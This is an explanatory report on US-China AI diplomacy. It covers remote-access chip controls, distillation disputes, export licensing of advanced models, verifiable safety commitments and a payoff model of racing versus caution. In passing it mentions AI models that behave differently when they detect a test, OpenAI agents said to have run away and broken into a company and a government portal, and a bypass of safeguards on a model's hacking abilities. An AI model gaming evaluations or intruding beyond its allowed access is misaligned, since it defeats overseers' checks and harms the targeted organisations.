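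A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it gives a Chinese company access to more than a set amount of computing power. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the precision of its arithmetic. Roughly 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips would reach that limit, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. Linked data centres count together towards the limit. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above it have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence.

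The limit is low. It equals 750,000 trillion operations a second at the 16-bit precision common in training. A data centre running continuously at that rate would need more than four years to reach 10^26 operations, the training-run size at which California's SB 53 starts to apply. A laboratory could rent just under the limit from several unconnected data centres, but the chips in a large training run have to work together.

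Chinese developers may already be feeling the effect. Z.ai's next flagship, GLM-5.5, was due in November but is late, and the new rule could delay it until early 2027 or beyond, according to an unnamed source in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). Someone familiar with Moonshot's operations said the gap between its major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if it lost all its overseas computing power. Paul Triolo expects the damage to vary, saying that Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on data centres abroad, while Z.ai and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei on systems built around its Ascend chips. He calls 2027 "a critical year" for learning whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs.

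On 23 November, four days after the presidents met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department also blacklisted a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba and six other companies in South-East Asia. According to Global Times' *Alibaba rejects US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary*, the department cited a significant risk that they were diverting chips or could start to, but described no specific violation by the subsidiary. Alibaba denied any diversion.

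### Do chip controls contradict the talks?

Beijing says the November rule violates what the presidents agreed. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said the restrictions "run counter to the common understandings reached by the two sides", as quoted in Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The Commerce Ministry used similar words in Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Neither ministry specified which understanding it meant or mentioned the AI Dialogue. The September AI clauses don't cover chips, so the rule doesn't breach them.

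The complaint is stronger as a point about incentives. A laboratory that admits an accident also reveals something about its abilities and weaknesses to the other government. Mint reported that the US Treasury, which leads the American side of the talks, directed and wrote the November rule with the National Security Council. A Chinese official deciding whether to pass on a warning would have to consider that the Americans reading it also help decide which Chinese companies get chips.

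Americans can answer that the rule only enforces an old policy. The Commerce Department said it brings remote access into line with the limits on shipping chips. Rush Doshi, who handled China policy on President Biden's National Security Council, thinks the timing was due to the domestic controversy around Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had resigned the week before. Neither explanation makes the rule less harmful to Moonshot, but both suggest that Washington wasn't trying to sabotage the AI talks.

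Washington has also loosened some controls. After Trump and Xi met in 2025, Trump said he would let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began to consider licences case by case. Its Bureau of Industry and Security requires applicants to show that the sales will not reduce supply for American customers, that the buyer screens its own customers, and that a third party has tested the product in the United States. Ten Chinese companies got approval to buy the chip.

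Beijing then restricted imports of Nvidia's H200 chips to reduce its dependence on American technology. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in November for permission to enter the mainland, and Nvidia has stopped shipping them, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Beijing evidently cares more about reducing that dependence than about getting American chips, so the old idea of trading chips for safety commitments looks less promising for both sides.

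China is also preparing its own technology controls, which it defends on safety grounds. On 16 October its commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's list of prohibited and restricted technology exports. The draft would cover core technology for models with at least 2 trillion parameters that were trained on "important data", and for models ranked among the world's top ten on measures such as performance. A Commerce Ministry spokesperson said the aim was to prevent misuse and "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). Exporters must already register such transfers in advance while the ministries finish the list, as ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains.

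Each government restricts AI technology in the name of security and treats the other's restrictions as an attempt to dominate. That need not prevent an agreement on safety. Washington and Moscow signed nuclear arms treaties while a Western embargo kept advanced computers out of the Soviet Union. But those treaties limited missiles, so the embargo was a side issue, whereas any limit on AI training would have to count the embargoed chips themselves.

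### Distillation and access to American models

Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of another, usually a more capable one. On 8 September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai, of distilling American models on an industrial scale since at least late 2024. Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026) reports that the developers allegedly sent requests through many routes to get around restrictions and shared bulk-bought subscriptions among their teams. The agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew about the distillation, and according to CyberScoop they called it "the core" of the companies' development strategy.

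China's Commerce Ministry called the claims groundless and said that distillation is common, including among American companies. It threatened countermeasures if Washington used distillation as a pretext. In October the US government told its civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI products, and the ministry objected again (*China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies*, People's Daily Online, 2026).

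The ministry is right that distillation is ordinary, since developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones. The dispute is about permission to distil other companies' models and how much Chinese progress depends on distillation. Moonshot credits Kimi K3's gains to changes in the model's architecture and denies that they came from distillation. Kyle Chan told VOA that American efforts to block distillation would mainly slow updates to existing models, while the limits on rented computing power would do more harm to the large training runs behind new flagships. If Chan is right, distillation explains part of the Chinese laboratories' speed but cannot replace the computing power they lack.

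Distillation is also a safety problem. According to Just Security, a copied model can keep much of the original's ability but lose many of its restrictions, and a developer that publishes the weights then spreads the ability without the safeguards. This makes distillation a natural subject for the AI Dialogue, and George Chen, a partner at the American advisory firm The Asia Group, thinks future meetings could address it (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). Beijing is unlikely to discuss conduct that it denies, but officials could avoid the question of who copied whom by discussing which tests any open-weight model should pass before release.

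Washington has also restricted foreign access to American models. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models, including foreigners on Anthropic's staff in the United States. Someone had reportedly bypassed the safeguards on the models' hacking abilities. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. Two weeks later the department exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) called the order unprecedented, because the department had not previously treated an AI model itself, or remote access to one, as an export.

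The order applied to Canadians and Britons as much as to Chinese users, so Beijing can't easily call it containment. But it makes joint testing seem less likely. CAISI tests open-weight Chinese models on its own servers, but Chinese evaluators have no such access to Mythos. To test the most capable American models as Washington tests Chinese ones, Beijing would need permission that the US government has withheld even from allies.

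### Which promises could outsiders check?

A promise that nobody can check may still be worth making, but a government will not give up much in return for it. The possible commitments on AI differ widely in this respect:

| Promise | What outsiders could check | What they would miss |
|---|---|---|
| A cap on advanced chips | Sales records, and the chips' location if they carry trackers | Smuggled chips and chips made at home |
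| No training run above an agreed size | Whether a large enough data centre exists | What its chips are computing |
| Safety tests published before release | Whether the results appeared on time and, for open-weight models, whether others can reproduce them | Bad results that the company kept private |
| Reports of serious incidents | Incidents that the victim notices | Near misses inside a laboratory |
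| A human in major military decisions | Almost nothing | Whether the human could have stopped the machine |

Chips are the easiest to check because they are physical goods with few makers. Under the November rule, exporters have to find out who ultimately owns a foreign data centre's customers. Monthly reports of the product, quantity, destination and parties can replace a licence when an American company uses the chips in one of five countries with a high risk of diversion, such as Malaysia. Lianhe Zaobao reported that members of Congress also want approved exports to carry location tracking. Officials could use such records to roughly estimate how much American computing power a Chinese company has.

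The checks under US export controls apply to Chinese buyers, but a treaty would have to work in both directions. American data centres hold far more chips than Chinese ones, and China has no records of them. Chinese inspectors would have to visit sites in Texas or Virginia, and neither Congress nor the companies seem likely to agree. The controls may also make Chinese laboratories' chips harder for American officials to count as developers move to Huawei, because Nvidia's sales records don't cover Huawei's Ascend chips.

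A promise to publish safety tests is the easiest kind to check, and both governments already know how to check it. Researchers can see whether a safety report came out by launch day, as SemiAnalysis did for 857 Chinese models, and they can repeat the tests on a model whose weights are public. A reproduced result can still be wrong, because some models behave differently when they detect a test. Outsiders also cannot test a model that a company uses only internally, and companies usually keep their most capable systems internal for some time.

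The rest depends heavily on goodwill because it is hard to verify. If a navy promises that an officer will approve each major attack, it can produce a log with the officer's name, but the log won't show whether the officer had time to look at the target. Nuclear arms control relied on counting large objects, such as missile silos, from satellites. Data centres are also visible from space, but the same building can be used to train a dangerous model or to recommend videos.

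### Neither government wants to slow down

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow the pace of improvements in their models' capabilities. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI agreed. Two days later Guo Jiakun told reporters that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026).

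Xinhua presented Guo's remark as an answer to the call for a slowdown. The Associated Press took it as an answer to another part of Amodei's essay, which called a Chinese lead a "grave danger" and urged Washington to keep its chip restrictions. Because the essay contained both ideas, the remark is a refusal to discuss a slowdown that would leave China behind, rather than a clear refusal to slow down. A Global Times editorial made that objection directly, calling the essay a "Cold War playbook".

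On the US side, Trump rejected the idea. The day after the essay appeared, he played down calls for the government to step in, saying that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to Business Standard's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). In his Shenzhen speech against AI regulation on 19 November, he called the technology "almost completely good" but said it had bad elements that people must manage carefully, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*. After meeting Xi that day, he told Fox News that both leaders wanted regulations.

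These positions leave more room for commitments than they seem to. A government can reject a pause and still require a test before release, as China does for chatbots. Amodei wrote that a global slowdown would need China's cooperation, and the head of China's Ministry of State Security has called for faster work on a system to prevent AI security risks. But neither government will accept a limit that would make it fall behind the other. Whether talks can help depends on what each side thinks it would gain by breaking such a limit.

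### The race in numbers

Suppose two countries each choose between caution, which means holding back a new model until it passes tests for dangerous abilities, and racing, which means releasing it at once. The scores below are invented, and a higher score is better for the country making the choice. In the first version, racing often hurts the country that does it. In the second, being ahead is worth almost any risk.

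| The country's choice | Its rival's choice | Score when accidents are costly | Score when a lead is decisive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caution | Caution | 4 | 4 |
| Racing | Caution | 3 | 5 |
| Caution | Racing | 0 | 0 |
| Racing | Racing | 2 | 2 |

When accidents would do serious damage, each country prefers caution if its rival is cautious (a payoff of 4 against 3) and racing if its rival races (2 against 0). Its choice therefore depends on what it expects the rival to do. If it thinks the rival is equally likely to do either, caution scores 2 on average and racing 2.5, so it races. If talks raise its estimate of the rival's caution to 80%, caution scores 3.2 and racing 2.8, so it holds the model back. Caution becomes the better choice once that estimate passes two-thirds. Talks can bring about this change by providing information, without penalties or concessions.

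When a lead is decisive, a country scores higher by racing whatever its rival does: 5 rather than 4 if the rival is cautious, and 2 rather than 0 if the rival races. Even a country certain that its rival will be cautious will therefore race. Both end up with 2, although both would prefer the 4 they would get if both were cautious. Monthly meetings and perfect mutual understanding will not change this outcome.

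Inspection can change that. Suppose outsiders catch half of all secret racing, and a country that is caught loses 4 points, perhaps through lost trade. Racing against a cautious rival then scores 5 minus 2, or 3, the same as in the first version, and talks become useful again. With the same treaty and penalty but only one cheat in five caught, the expected loss is 0.8, and racing still scores higher, at 4.2 against 4 for caution.

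Which version is closer to the truth depends on three things. The first is how long a lead lasts. This year's estimates put Chinese models about four to eight months behind American ones, and a lead that rivals close within a year matters less than Trump's remark implies. But if AI soon does most of the work of improving AI, a lead of a few months could grow.

Another question is who an accident would harm. OpenAI's runaway agents broke into an American company and an Australian government portal, which supports the view that an accident can harm the developer's own country and its allies. But this example will not persuade a country that believes it can contain its own models and that only its rival is careless.

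The last question is whether cheating can be detected. A model released without tests is easy to notice, but one that a laboratory trains and uses in secret is not. Because the governments face the choice again every few months, the prospect of losing the other's cooperation can deter a country from cheating even in the second version, but only if the other side can see what it did.

Leaders act on what they believe about these facts, and they may believe different things about different subjects. Warnings about accidents fit the first version well, since neither side gains if the other mistakes a malfunction for an attack. Limits on model capabilities look more like the second, at least to anyone who thinks the winner takes everything. This may be why the September agreement covered a channel for incidents but left out limits.

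The example also treats each country as a single player. Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance at RSIS in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that the competition itself will change little because companies on both sides will keep seeking an advantage. A government that chose caution would still have to make its labs comply, and neither country has a law requiring tests for dangerous capabilities before a model is released.

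### Who favours the dialogue, and who doubts it

Few specialists in either country oppose talks, but they disagree about how much talks can achieve. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told VOA that the realistic goal is to learn how each country sees the risks and what it can do about them at home. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thinks September's modest results may be close to the most that relations allow, because the United States is ahead and China is near enough to believe it can catch up. This is roughly the second version of the race. He still sees value in the talks as a way to build confidence.

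Two supporters disagree about whether trust must come first, which affects what the officials should do next. George Chen expects substance "only after mutual trust is built", which would mean starting with meetings and easy subjects. Sun Chenghao argues that the incident channel does not need strategic trust first, only an acknowledgement that both countries are vulnerable. Moscow and Washington set up their hotline at a time of deep mistrust, which supports Sun's view, but Beijing's record of unanswered calls is evidence for Chen's.

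The most practical objection is the fear of leaking secrets, which the distillation dispute has increased on the American side. China also has reason to worry, since Americans such as Jeannette Chu value the talks as a way to find Chinese weaknesses. Singer proposes comparing testing methods but withholding specialist knowledge, which would protect most secrets but also remove much of what engineers would find useful.

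Another worry is that one side will use the talks to buy time. From the American point of view, Beijing could keep meeting and promising little while its laboratories catch up. The evidence for this is mixed. In June, a month after the Beijing summit, the Trump administration held off blacklisting DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). An interagency panel had already approved the blacklisting. The administration was concerned about relations in general, so the AI talks may have had little to do with the decision. By November it was tightening controls in the week of a summit.

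Chinese officials, in turn, suspect that Washington wants to lock in the rules while it is ahead. They say they take AI safety seriously but object to measures that would stop China from catching up. This objection is strong against a cap on computing power, which would preserve the present ranking, but much weaker against a rule on what a model may do. For example, a requirement that no released model help anyone make a pathogen would burden the leader and the follower about equally.

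Hawks in Washington also fear that China will use the dialogue to win looser export controls on chips. They have some grounds, because Chinese diplomats pressed the subject in Geneva. So far Beijing has won no such concession through the AI talks. The H200 decision came before the talks began and followed months of lobbying by Nvidia. Bessent said after Shenzhen that he expected no change in policy on Nvidia's exports.

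Lawmakers in Congress are trying this month to add tighter chip controls and a ban on access to restricted chips through cloud services to the annual defence bill. If the provisions become law, American negotiators could no longer trade those controls away, which would reassure the hawks but leave Bessent with less to offer He Lifeng. On 3 December Qiu Wenxing, a minister at the Chinese embassy in Washington, criticised the habit of treating trade as a security question and said he wanted 2027 to be a "year of implementation" for the two countries.
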